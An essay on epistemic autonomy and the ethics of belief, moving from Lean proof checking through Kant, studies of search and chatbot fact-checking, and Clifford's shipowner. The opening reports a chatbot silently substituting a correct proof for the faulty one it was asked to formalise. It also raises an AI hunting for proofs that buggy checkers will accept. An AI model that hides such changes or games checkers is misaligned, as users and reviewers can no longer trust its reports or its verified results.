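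A correct Lean proof does not mean that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot replaced it with a correct one, using (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so. They also found milder mismatches between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one estimate needs control of four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the Lean version. As they acknowledge, none of this casts doubt on the theorems, but the mismatches matter to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument or borrow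 a step from it.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug, and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it because of a different one. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, found it somewhat reassuring that the false proof had needed both bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was less impressed, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. A second checker protects well against accidental errors, since two programs seldom have the same fault, but less well against an AI system searching for anything both will accept.

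Lean's developers fixed the bug within days and have since added four more checkers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote that proof under close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked it. Using one Lean checker to verify another is circular, much as Alston found it circular to check one's eyesight by looking, but the circularity is mild because several programs by different people now have to agree. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent.

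Most people will never run any of these programs. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Everyone else who believes that Lean accepted the proof is relying on somebody's word. But the claim is simple, and anybody with a big enough computer could expose a lie, so trusting it is much closer to trusting a stranger's directions than to trusting the charm paper.

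Lean can't help us judge what a theorem means for other questions. Valiant modelled his conjecture on the more famous P ≠ NP, which is roughly the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. After the two proofs, Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 percent and thought a proof might come at any time, perhaps within days. Fortnow's opinion, published the same day on Computational Complexity, was that a proof remains far out of reach for people and machines alike.

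## Kant's case for thinking for oneself

In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant complained about a man who has a book to understand for him, a pastor to be his conscience and a physician to choose his diet, and so has no need to think as long as he can pay. Kant believed that most people lived like this out of laziness and cowardice, which made it easy for others to become their guardians. Someone who believed a mathematical claim such as VP ≠ VNP only because the proof-checking program Lean had accepted a proof would likewise be relying on the program instead of their own understanding.

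Johann Friedrich Zöllner, a clergyman, had asked in a Berlin magazine what enlightenment was, and suggested that people answer this question before they began enlightening anyone. Kant replied that enlightenment is people's emergence from an immaturity they have imposed on themselves. By immaturity he meant the inability to use one's own understanding without somebody else's guidance.

*Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, distinguishes two forms of this immaturity. The first is like that of a toddler in a baby walker, who can't yet walk alone. A reader who takes his opinions from a book isn't really thinking, in Kant's sense, because he doesn't hold them for reasons he appreciates himself. The second is like that of a child on leading strings, who can walk but goes where an adult steers him. A churchgoer shows this form when he could see the flaw in a sermon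 but lets the pastor lead him past it.

Kant had no general objection to believing other people. He accepted that someone can know of a great man's death from letters and official announcements. Notes from his lectures suggest that he objected to relying on others only where people can find the answer by reason alone, as he thought they could in morals and metaphysics. (The notes are inconsistent about mathematics.) By that rule, the pastor is a much better example of misplaced reliance than the physician. What a food does to the body is an empirical matter, so Kant had no principled reason to object to his reader asking a doctor about it. *Kant on Enlightenment* calls his objection to hired experts too drastic, since dividing work makes sense.

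Kant also didn't want people to act on every conclusion they reached. An officer must obey an order he thinks mistaken, though he may criticise it in print afterwards, and a citizen must pay a tax even if he has attacked it in a pamphlet. Kant called writing for the reading public the "public use" of reason, and he held that it must always be free. He called what someone says and does in an official post the "private use", which he thought a government may restrict. By analogy, a patient could take the medicine a doctor prescribes and still publish an article arguing against it.

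Kant's complaint is easy to accept if the guardians are frauds. But if the book is accurate, the pastor is wise, and the physician is right far more often than the patient, someone who defers to them will have more true beliefs than he could have reached alone, and it is less obvious what he has done wrong.

### Why refusing help seems irrational

Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, estimated for a class on critical reasoning that reading all of Wikipedia in one language would take about 287,000 hours, or 143 years of full-time work. Wikipedia is only a non-technical summary of human knowledge, so someone who insisted on checking everything would have to do without most of what other people know.

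Elizabeth Fricker rejected Foley's argument that self-trust commits people to trusting strangers, but she thinks that refusing all dependence on others is irrational. In *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006), she considered an ideal knower who takes nobody's word for anything, which a being with superhuman powers might manage. Humans, however, often know that someone else is better placed to answer a question, is sincere, and faces no disagreement from anyone equally qualified. If they still prefer their own opinion, they misjudge the evidence.

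Zagzebski adds that deference need not reduce a person's intellectual autonomy. She understands autonomy as governing one's own thinking, and someone who conscientiously decides to believe her doctor is still doing that. Kant's reader might meet this standard if he had looked into the physician's record before paying him, but he would not if he chose a physician to save himself the trouble of thinking, however good the physician was.

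The American philosopher Michael Huemer attacked the ideal more directly in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He compared three ways of dealing with a publicly disputed question: believing what most experts believe, weighing the arguments oneself, and forming no opinion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who want the truth should use the most reliable method they have.
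2. Experts generally know more about the question than a layperson and have spent much longer on it.
3. If most of them agree, their answer is more likely to be right than one that the layperson works out.
4. If they are evenly divided between two answers, half of them are wrong despite their advantages, so a layperson who weighs the same arguments can't expect to do well either and should suspend judgment.
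5. In both situations, weighing the arguments oneself is not the best method.

Critics often object that people have to think critically to find the experts. Huemer can reply that finding an expert is usually easier than answering the question oneself, just as it is easier to find a good cardiologist than to read a heart scan. The reply is weaker when people's existing beliefs affect whether they become experts. Surveys have found that most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God while most other philosophers don't, but this may only be because believers are more likely to take up the specialism. A layperson who wants to know whether God exists must then decide whose opinions to count, and there is no neutral way to do it.

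Huemer's own conclusion is also disputed, and he reached it by weighing arguments. He could say that he is an expert on the subject, but most of his readers are not. By his own standard, they should ask what most philosophers think of critical thinking, and most philosophers teach it.

### Searching online to check the news

People who distrust experts often tell one another to do their own research, and public campaigns give similar advice about suspicious news stories. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments with Americans between late 2019 and late 2021. They picked the most popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality sites across the political spectrum. Participants rated each article's main claim as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine.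 Professional fact-checkers, usually five or six per article, rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct.

In the first and fifth experiments, one group searched online before judging an article and another did not. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched online, and judged it again. Participants usually saw the articles within two or three days of publication, but the third experiment reused the second one's articles some months later. The fourth used only articles about Covid-19.

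The table shows how much searching raised the percentage of people who called an article true. The last column, calculated from those results, gives the share of articles that would have to be true for searching to create more true beliefs than false ones. If searching raises belief in false articles by *a* points and in true ones by *b*, that share is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Share that must be true |
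|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | 44% |
| 2. Before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | 77% |
| 3. Same articles, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | 58% |
| 4. Covid-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | 69% |
| 5. Separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 | 42% |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called one true changed their answer to "false".

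But searching also tended to raise belief in true articles, especially those from low-quality sites, although the increases in the second and fourth experiments could be due to chance. Most news that people read online is true, so someone who looked up every story might gain more true beliefs than false ones. People probably look up stories that seem suspicious, though, and more of those are false. The experiments suggest that searching makes people more willing to believe what they have read, with too little regard for whether it is true, but they don't show that research makes people worse informed.

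In the fifth experiment, software recorded what Google had shown people. Among those who searched about false articles, 38 percent saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15 percent of those who searched about true ones. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63 percent of those that used both words did. Reliable publications were unlikely to use the phrase, so searching for it made unreliable sites more likely to appear. Researchers call this lack of reliable information for a search term a data void.

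Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites, and made no clear difference among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers didn't decide who saw which results, so this can't prove that the unreliable results caused the increase. The fact-checkers also disagreed fairly often. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict would have stood even if one fact-checker had changed their vote, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in some of the experiments.

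In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) went back to the recorded searches and found that people who recognised a false article had made more searches, and borrowed fewer words from its headline, than those who believed it. The researchers then gave 200 new people a misleading article each to look up, and gave some of them a tip, such as to use their own words. About 59 percent recognised the article as false, and the tips did not significantly change the quality of the sites people found. This was not a replication of the original experiments, because everyone searched and there was no comparison group of people who didn't.

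### Asking a chatbot

Many people now put such questions to a chatbot, which is closer to consulting Kant's physician than to searching. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots designed to lean left or right. The chatbots also consulted fact-checking sites and were right between 80 and 91 percent of the time. People rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after using the chatbot. Trust in a true headline rose by about one point when the chatbot correctly called it true and fell by about as much when the chatbot wrongly called it false. People resisted a little more when the chatbot wrongly called a false headline true, with trust rising by 0.3 to 0.5 points, compared with a fall of about 0.8 when it correctly called such a headline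 false.

The chatbot's politics made surprisingly little difference. These people's beliefs generally improved because they mostly deferred to an adviser that was usually right, but they had little protection when it was wrong.

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, built a chatbot that Kant might have preferred, because it refused to answer questions and coached people in judging sources for themselves. The researchers gave 261 people one of three health questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. With ordinary search results, 66 percent answered correctly. When an AI-written summary with a deliberately wrong answer appeared above the results, 43 percent did. When the chatbot was added to that page, 52 percent did, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. People with the chatbot spent about three minutes talking to it, and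 one told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Only 42 percent of people with the chatbot opened any search result, compared with 85 percent of those who had ordinary results.

Kant compared people who have always had guardians to children who have never walked alone, and said that they would learn after falling a few times. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, offer some support for his worry about those who never try. They followed 67 people for a month as they sorted real news items from fake ones and discussed them with a chatbot. The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percent while people were using it, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without it was 15 percent lower than at the start. The sample is small, and boredom may explain some of the decline.

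The search experiments show a weakness in Kant's comparison. A child who falls over knows it, and Morris found out within minutes whether the directions to the Sears Tower were good. But someone who reads five websites about an engineered famine and believes them all may never learn that she was wrong, so she can repeat the mistake for years while feeling more experienced each time.

Nathan Ballantyne, Jared Celniker and David Dunning raise a related worry in *Do Your Own Research*. Dunning and Carmen Sanchez had earlier found that beginners learning to diagnose imaginary zombie diseases started out cautious, but after a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. A few evenings of reading about vaccines could make people overconfident in the same way. Andrew Buzzell and Regina Rini describe doing one's own research as an attempt at "epistemic superheroism". People normally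 cope with too much information by relying on others to sort it. Buzzell and Rini argue that those who withdraw that trust and try to work everything out alone become more vulnerable to irrational beliefs, partly because some of what they find is designed to mislead them.

### Understanding the answer

All this evidence concerns accuracy, but Kant's reader might also want to understand why his diet is good for him, which the physician's word alone won't tell him. The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills describes this kind of understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and work out what would follow if the facts were somewhat different. A patient who knows only that grapefruit is bad for him will not know whether to avoid grapefruit marmalade. If he understands that grapefruit interferes with one of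 his pills, he can at least ask whether the marmalade does too.

Jäger thinks some authorities are valuable mainly because they help people understand. He calls them Socratic, after Socrates, who questioned people while claiming to know little himself. A Socratic authority may not know the answer, but can introduce people to new reasons and help them see how much weight their old ones deserve. The grandmother who asked how many fish were holding up the yacht was doing this, though she knew the answer. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger contrasts this approach with Zagzebski's, which he calls Hobbesian after Thomas Hobbes, who wanted subjects to submit to their sovereign's judgment.

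The best objection is that understanding gives people a reason to think about a question but no reason to believe their own answer to it. The patient can accept the physician's advice today and spend the next month finding out why it is correct. If he instead trusts his own theory and it is false, he won't understand his diet, however clear it seems to him.

In *Do Your Own Research!* (2022), Neil Levy recommends something close to this. He thinks laypeople who investigate expert subjects to settle the truth are likely to lose knowledge they already had. But they can gain understanding if they explore dogmatically, which means expecting that they won't be able to confirm the experts' view or refute its rivals. A reader who came across an impressive argument against vaccination would then try to work out where it goes wrong.

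This is good advice for a reader who defers to the right experts. If she grew up in a community that distrusts doctors and follows a quack, exploring dogmatically will keep the evidence against him from changing her mind. Levy's method works only if someone has already chosen the authority well, and it gives her little help in noticing if they haven't.

### Intellectual character

Kant told a story about a scholar so absorbed in his books that when a servant screamed that a room was on fire, he answered that such things were his wife's concern. She may well have been better at running the house, but the scholar seems wrong to have delegated so completely that he could no longer tell when he needed to act himself.

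Robert Roberts and Jay Wood's *Intellectual Virtues* (2007) treats autonomy as a character trait that other people help to form. Teachers, critics and role models regulate how someone thinks, and an autonomous person has made their standards her own but can resist them when they are out of place. A young historian may at first check her footnotes because her supervisor insists on it. Later she does it because she cares about getting them right, and would do it even if a new employer told her not to bother. On this account, she is more autonomous than someone who never had a supervisor.

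The philosopher Sarah Wright, whose argument Jäger summarises, thinks preemption is bad for the authorities' characters too. An expert whose belief is supposed to replace everyone else's reasons may conclude that it should also replace any reasons they offer her, and so become closed-minded. That conclusion doesn't follow from Zagzebski's view, which requires people to defer to those who are better placed but doesn't require the better placed to stop listening. But experts who spend their careers among people who never question them could easily become closed-minded anyway.

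An obvious objection to valuing character even at the expense of accuracy is that traits such as courage and curiosity are admirable largely because they help people find the truth. If they regularly led a man to reject correct medical advice, his friends would call him stubborn. He can also protect his character with very little loss of accuracy if he actually practises thinking for himself on questions where mistakes do little harm and soon come to light, such as why the bread didn't rise, and asks the physician about his heart.

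### Moral beliefs

Kant was most concerned about deference to pastors. In his later *Anthropology*, he said that everyone must answer for their own conduct in moral matters, and that a clergyman cannot take over that responsibility. Many philosophers who are happy to learn chemistry from others are uneasy about learning morality that way.

Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. If the friend is right and Eleanor has good reason to trust her, Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks that she should have tried to understand why. Eleanor can't justify herself to her family, and she doesn't know whether the same reasons apply to leather shoes. When she refuses a steak,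 she does the right thing, but not for the reason that makes it right, such as the suffering of animals.

Some of Hills's critics think this gives too much weight to an odd example. Paulina Sliwa points out that people ask for moral advice all the time. A woman dividing her late father's furniture with a brother she dislikes may know that her sense of fairness is unreliable that week. Asking a friend what would be fair seems more responsible than trusting her own judgment.

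David Enoch's argument is about the people a moral mistake would harm. Suppose someone judges correctly in 60 percent of such decisions and his friend in 80 percent. If he follows his own judgment rather than his friend's, he will wrong other people in 40 cases out of 100 instead of 20. He can hardly justify the 20 additional wrongs to the people harmed by saying that it was important for him to work out the answer himself.

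This is very hard to answer when other people bear the consequences. Hills can still say that he should try to understand why his friend was right, and Enoch can agree. In practice, it is hard to find out that the friend is right 80 percent of the time. A patient can see whether the headaches stop, but a person can assess a friend's moral judgments only by using his own moral judgment, which is what is in doubt. He may have a partial check if he often comes to regret his decisions and finds that his friend had objected to them at the time.

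### A majority of 101

John Stuart Mill thought that other people benefit when someone thinks for himself, even if he gets the answer wrong. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that truth gains more from the errors of a person who has studied a question and thought it through than from the true opinions of people who hold them only because they don't let themselves think. Mill's claim seems too strong as a general rule, but a result the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, a year after Kant's essay, shows how it can be true.

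Suppose 101 people face a question with two possible answers. Each can think it through alone and be right 60 percent of the time, or copy an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time. Every one of them will be more accurate by copying. But if they all copy, their majority is simply the adviser's opinion, and it is right 80 percent of the time. If they all think independently, the chance that at least 51 of them are right is

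Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), for *k* from 51 to 101

or about 98 percent. Just 17 such people would be enough to do slightly better than the adviser.

Allan Hazlett answers the charge that wanting to think for oneself is selfish by pointing to the social value of beliefs that people don't take from others. In the example, those who think for themselves give up 20 points of their own accuracy but improve what the whole group can learn. Finnur Dellsén applies a similar idea to experts in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020). Outsiders take agreement among scientists as a sign that the scientists are right, but the sign is much weaker if most of them have only adopted a famous colleague's view. Dellsén therefore thinks experts should judge the evidence in their field for themselves, while laypeople usually need not.

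The sacrifice is also avoidable. The 101 people can each work out an answer, vote, and then all believe the majority's answer, so that everyone is right 98 percent of the time. The group benefits from each person reporting an independent judgment, but nobody has to go on believing their own judgment after the count. The physicist who publishes a signal she expects to vanish helps her colleagues in the same way.

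The main objection is that people who think for themselves often don't think independently. Suppose a misleading story has spread about a quarter of the questions, and each person is right only 40 percent of the time on those and two times in three on the rest. Each person is still right 60 percent of the time on average. But the majority is now nearly always wrong on the questions affected by the story, so it is right only about 75 percent of the time overall, and copying the adviser would be better. The people who typed "engineered famine" into Google were each doing their own research, but they were using a phrase from the same article, and most of their searches returned at least one unreliable site.

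Groups benefit most when someone who thinks differently also knows something different. Hicks gives the example of ACT-UP, a group of AIDS activists, few of whom had any scientific training. They learned enough to challenge public health officials who were competent but unresponsive to patients' concerns. Hicks adds that this probably takes a great deal of organisation and hard work, and that the resulting expertise is very narrow. Few people who read casually about a disease do comparable work.

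### When thinking for oneself is worth it

In *Why Think for Yourself?*, the American philosopher Jonathan Matheson starts from the fact that for nearly every question, somebody else is better placed to find the answer. He argues that thinking for oneself can still be worthwhile because people want understanding from inquiry as well as true belief, and nobody else can do their understanding for them. Elsewhere he describes intellectual autonomy as a virtue that consists largely in judging well when to rely on one's own thinking and when on other people's, and in acting on that judgment out of love for the truth.

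This account is sensible but relies mostly on the person's own judgment, which may be what was unreliable in the first place. People who fall into data voids presumably think they have judged well. Some of the evidence suggests more definite advice. Thinking for oneself is safest on questions where people soon discover their mistakes, and most useful to others when one has evidence they lack. It is most dangerous where an error will harm other people and the thinker may never discover it.

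By these standards, Kant's three guardians deserve different degrees of deference. The reader would do well to argue with his book, since a mistake about most books does little harm and he will come to understand the book by working through its argument. He should discuss his moral questions with the pastor and ask for reasons, though he might sometimes follow the pastor's advice before he fully sees the point of it. He can usually leave his diet to the physician. Kant himself allowed a man to postpone his own enlightenment for a short time, so someone with a fever could take the physician's advice tonight and read about the illness when he is better.

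## Clifford's shipowner and the ethics of belief

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner whose belief put other people at risk. The man is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. It was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and he has begun to doubt whether it is seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will surely protect these families, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

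Clifford thought the owner was guilty of these deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". The owner's sincerity was no excuse, because he had reached his belief by stifling his doubts. Clifford then changed the ending so that the ship arrives safely, on this voyage and many later ones, and wrote that this would diminish the owner's guilt "not one jot". He held that an act is right or wrong for ever once it is done, and that a lucky result would only keep the owner from being found out.

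Nobody drowns in the second version, so the owner can't be guilty of killing anyone. Most legal systems also punish a drunk driver who kills somebody more severely than one who gets home. But Clifford is right that the owner had the same evidence in both versions and took the same risk with other people's lives. If ships in that condition sank on one voyage in twenty, nineteen in twenty owners who reasoned this way would see their ship arrive, and most of them would probably worry less the next time.

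### Believing without evidence

Clifford blamed the owner for his belief as well as for letting the ship sail. One might object that only the action was wrong, since the owner could have had the ship examined however sure he was. Clifford agreed that he should have, but thought that a man who already believes his ship is sound, or wants to believe it, can't investigate the question as fairly as someone in doubt. He also thought that no belief is private, because people who believe carelessly encourage others to be careless about telling them the truth. He concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

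Evidentialism is the view that people should believe only what their evidence supports. Clifford's version makes this a moral duty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) explains, one can reach his conclusion by adding a moral duty to fulfil one's epistemic duties, but that addition needs its own argument. Such an argument is easy to supply for the shipowner, but much harder for a man who believes, on thin evidence, that his grandfather once met Dickens. Clifford answered that believing such things makes people credulous in general. However, he gave no evidence that carelessness about trivial beliefs leads to carelessness about important ones, even though his essay argues that beliefs need sufficient evidence.

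His principle also leaves out an important case, because it only tells people when not to believe. Ichikawa (2024), in *The Ethics of Belief (From a Philosophical Perspective)*, treats the choice between such negative rules and positive ones as a central question in the field. Suppose the owner had formed no opinion about whether the ship was sound and let her sail anyway. He would have obeyed Clifford's principle, and the same people would have drowned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a second principle to Clifford, in Peter van Inwagen's wording, which forbids ignoring evidence relevant to one's beliefs, but taken literally it doesn't cover an owner who has no belief about the ship either. A rule about belief therefore can't replace a rule about what to do when one is unsure.

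### What a chemist can and cannot tell us

Clifford imagined a busy man who says he has no time to study the questions on which he has opinions, and replied, "Then he should have no time to believe." But in the second part of the essay, on the weight of authority, he allowed us to trust experts if we have reasonable grounds for trusting their veracity (that they are trying to tell the truth), their knowledge (that they have had the chance to find it out) and their judgment (that they have used this chance properly). Clifford complained that most people trust a witness once they are satisfied either that he is honest or that he could not be mistaken, without checking both.

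A chemist who says that certain substances combine to make another meets these conditions, unless we know something against his character or judgment. We may never repeat the experiment, but we can understand enough to see that a person could, and that this chemist probably has. Clifford also thought that the chemist's authority was valid because other chemists check his work. But if the chemist adds that an atom of oxygen has kept the same weight and rate of vibration throughout all time, we have no right to believe him, because no experiment could have shown this.

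The speaker must have been able to check the claim himself. We may believe an Arctic explorer about the depth of the sea where he measured it. But an old whaler who says that the ice is 300 feet thick all the way to the Pole had no means of checking this, even if somebody else could.

Clifford was right to doubt the chemist about oxygen, though he did not know the claim was false. Astronomers have since worked out that stars make oxygen, so no atom of it has existed throughout all time. Yet this discovery also shows how hard it is to judge what people could ever find out. In the third part of the essay, Clifford allowed beliefs that go beyond experience if they assume that what we don't know is like what we do. He accepted that there is hydrogen in the sun because sunlight shows the same bright lines as hydrogen in a laboratory. Astronomers later used the same kind of inference to learn a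 good deal about the history of oxygen. A layperson who wants to apply Clifford's test to a surprising claim may therefore have to ask an expert whether experts could know it.

Clifford's rule for people who pass on what they have heard is too strict. He wrote that anyone who accepts a statement from somebody else without testing it "is out of court; his word is worth nothing at all." He thought that even a belief everybody shares is worthless unless at least one person had the means of knowing it was true. No one person had all the evidence for the result of the physics paper with 99 authors, so the rule would make that result worthless. Clifford could have avoided this by requiring that somebody had tested each part.

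### James's reply

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James argued that Clifford was too afraid of being wrong. People want to believe truths as well as to avoid errors, and someone who waits for sufficient evidence before believing anything may miss important truths. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

James didn't allow people to believe whatever they liked. The choice between two beliefs had to meet three conditions:

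- It is living, meaning that both beliefs strike the person as real possibilities.
- It is forced, meaning that there is no way to avoid it. Someone deciding whether to go out with or without an umbrella can stay at home, so that choice isn't forced.
- It is momentous, because the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the person can't reverse the decision later. His example was an invitation to join the explorer Fridtjof Nansen's expedition to the North Pole.

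The question must also be one that evidence can't settle. James thought that our feelings may, and must, decide such questions, because leaving them open is also a decision. A man who puts off proposing to a woman until he is certain she will be an angel at home loses her as surely as if he had married someone else. James had mainly religion in mind, and on most scientific questions he agreed with Clifford that people should wait for the evidence.

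The shipowner's choice was living, forced and momentous in James's sense, but James's argument doesn't excuse him because evidence could have settled the question. A shipwright could have examined the hull. James also defended a right to believe "at our own risk", whereas the owner's belief put the emigrants at risk.

James was most persuasive about beliefs that help to make themselves true. In his example, a few robbers can loot a train because each passenger expects to fight alone. If all the passengers believed that the others would join them, they would resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cancer patient who has read that people who firmly expect to survive are more likely to do so. Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, considers a sick scientist who will learn many more truths if she recovers. Even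 someone who cares only about truth then has some reason to favour a belief that helps her recover, though Weber distinguishes this merit from support by the evidence. Confidence might likewise make a ship's crew work the pumps harder, but the owner's confidence on shore does not make the ship more seaworthy.

### Whether anyone can choose what to believe

Clifford blames the owner for a belief, but people don't seem able to choose their beliefs. James himself admitted that nobody can, by trying, believe he is well while roaring with rheumatism in bed, or believe that the two one-dollar bills in his pocket make a hundred dollars. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century English friar, thought the idea of believing at will was contradictory, since believing something requires it to appear true and people can't choose how things appear to them. If nobody can believe at will, it seems unfair to say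 that anyone ought to have believed something else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) describes four kinds of control that William Alston distinguished in 1988. People can do some things just by deciding to, such as picturing a pink elephant. They can do others at once if conditions allow, such as turning on a light when the electricity is working. They can do others only over time, such as training for a marathon over several months. And they can influence some things without aiming at a particular result, as when someone spends time with relatives of a different political party and her own views shift. Most philosophers deny that people have the first kind of control over belief, but hardly anyone denies that they have some of the others.

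The owner had enough control over his belief for Clifford to blame him. He couldn't just decide to believe that the ship was unsound, but he could have hired a surveyor and would then almost certainly have believed the report. He also chose to dwell on the ship's safe voyages and dismiss his doubts, and Clifford blamed him for having "knowingly and willingly worked himself into that frame of mind". On this answer, the duty concerns how people inquire, and what they believe depends on how well they inquire.

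Some evidentialists say that people's only epistemic duty is to respond properly to the evidence they already have. On this view, an owner who left a surveyor's report unopened in his desk could be believing as he should, though he might be breaking a moral duty to read it. McWilliams (2023) replies in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire* that, on plausible accounts of what it is to have evidence, believing well sometimes requires inquiry. *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* also argues that duties to gather evidence are epistemic, partly because people criticise one another's thinking when they gather evidence badly.

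How much inquiry the duty requires is a more practical question. Hall and Johnson argued in 1998 that people have an epistemic obligation to gather evidence. As a general rule, this obligation would be endless, since one can always gather more evidence about almost anything. Gathering evidence can also backfire. Millar, in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity*, argues that where experts clearly agree on a scientific question, laypeople have a duty not to read material that contradicts the experts unless they need to. People tend to accept claims they can't assess, even when warned about them. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people read statements about a crime, some of which the researchers had labelled untrue. Those who had to do a second task while reading let the untrue statements affect how severely they judged the criminal.

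Clifford would have been appalled, since he called suppressing one's doubts and avoiding books that raise them "one long sin against mankind". But he and Millar disagree less about the ship. Experts had reached no consensus that it was sound, so Millar's rule gives the owner no excuse for ignoring his doubts. He needed to ask somebody who understood shipbuilding rather than read about it himself, and asking such a person is how most people can best meet a duty to inquire.

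### Whether high stakes raise the standard

A dockworker has bet a shilling that the ship will arrive. He knows everything about her that the owner knows. Some philosophers would say that he may have enough evidence to believe she is sound while the owner, with two hundred lives depending on the answer, does not. They call this pragmatic encroachment. Begby (2023), in *Opportunity Costs and Resource Allocation Problems*, points out that on this view practical stakes are not themselves evidence. They help to determine how much evidence a belief needs. (Rudner's argument about poisoned drugs and belt buckles made a similar claim about scientists who accept a hypothesis.)

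In moral encroachment, the stakes are moral, such as the wrong of thinking badly of an innocent person. Clifford gives a fitting example, in which agitators on an island accused members of a religious minority of stealing children. A commission found the accused innocent, and the agitators could easily have learned this themselves. On this view, they needed more evidence to believe the accusation than to believe that the minority held its services on Saturdays. The shipowner shows how people can misuse the idea. He dismissed his suspicions of the builders as ungenerous, when he should have worried more about wronging the passengers.

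Encroachment has the odd consequence that the owner might become justified in believing the ship is sound just by selling her, because he would then have much less at stake. A defender can reply that the owner's credence should stay the same, and that only his right to treat the question as closed has changed. This seems reasonable, because someone who closes a question stops looking for evidence, and that matters more when lives depend on the answer. But if credences should ignore the stakes, we can also explain most of these cases by saying that people need a higher credence before acting on a belief when a mistake would be worse.

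### When everyone in the port is mistaken

In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) defends many people whom Clifford would condemn. He calls a belief bad, roughly, if it conflicts with what the relevant authorities believe even though the evidence or the authorities' opinion is widely available. Examples include the beliefs that vaccines are dangerous and that climate change is a hoax. Levy argues that people usually reach such beliefs by responding reasonably to evidence about whom to trust. A visitor who follows a tourist office's map and gets lost because pranksters altered it has not reasoned badly. Levy would therefore rather clean up people's sources of information than teach them to think more critically.

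Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, object that this makes it too easy to count as rational. They point to colonial explorers who relied on their own side for navigation but refused life-saving advice about food from indigenous people. The explorers trusted plenty of testimony, but mistakenly ignored outsiders. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replies that he never recommended uncritical deference. He thinks people with bad beliefs do judge their sources, but start from false beliefs about who is reliable and aren't to blame for those false beliefs. He adds that a layperson who seems to have caught an expert in an error should usually suspect that the mistake is her own, and should never conclude that the expert is wrong without help from others with expertise.

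That is good advice for someone who disagrees with climate scientists, but it is much less helpful for someone whose community has taught her to regard a crank as an expert, because she will probably ask the wrong people for help. Levy can still say that she isn't to blame, but that is less plausible if, like the explorers, she turned down good advice from someone she had no reason to distrust except that he was an outsider.

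The shipowner can't use Levy's defence, because he had doubts and an obvious way to settle them. If every surveyor in the port had secretly taken bribes from the shipbuilders and passed every ship, an owner with a clean certificate would be like the visitor with the altered map, and the surveyors would deserve the blame. Clifford allowed for something like this. He asked who was responsible when people had learned from the cradle to fear doubt, and clearly meant to blame their teachers.

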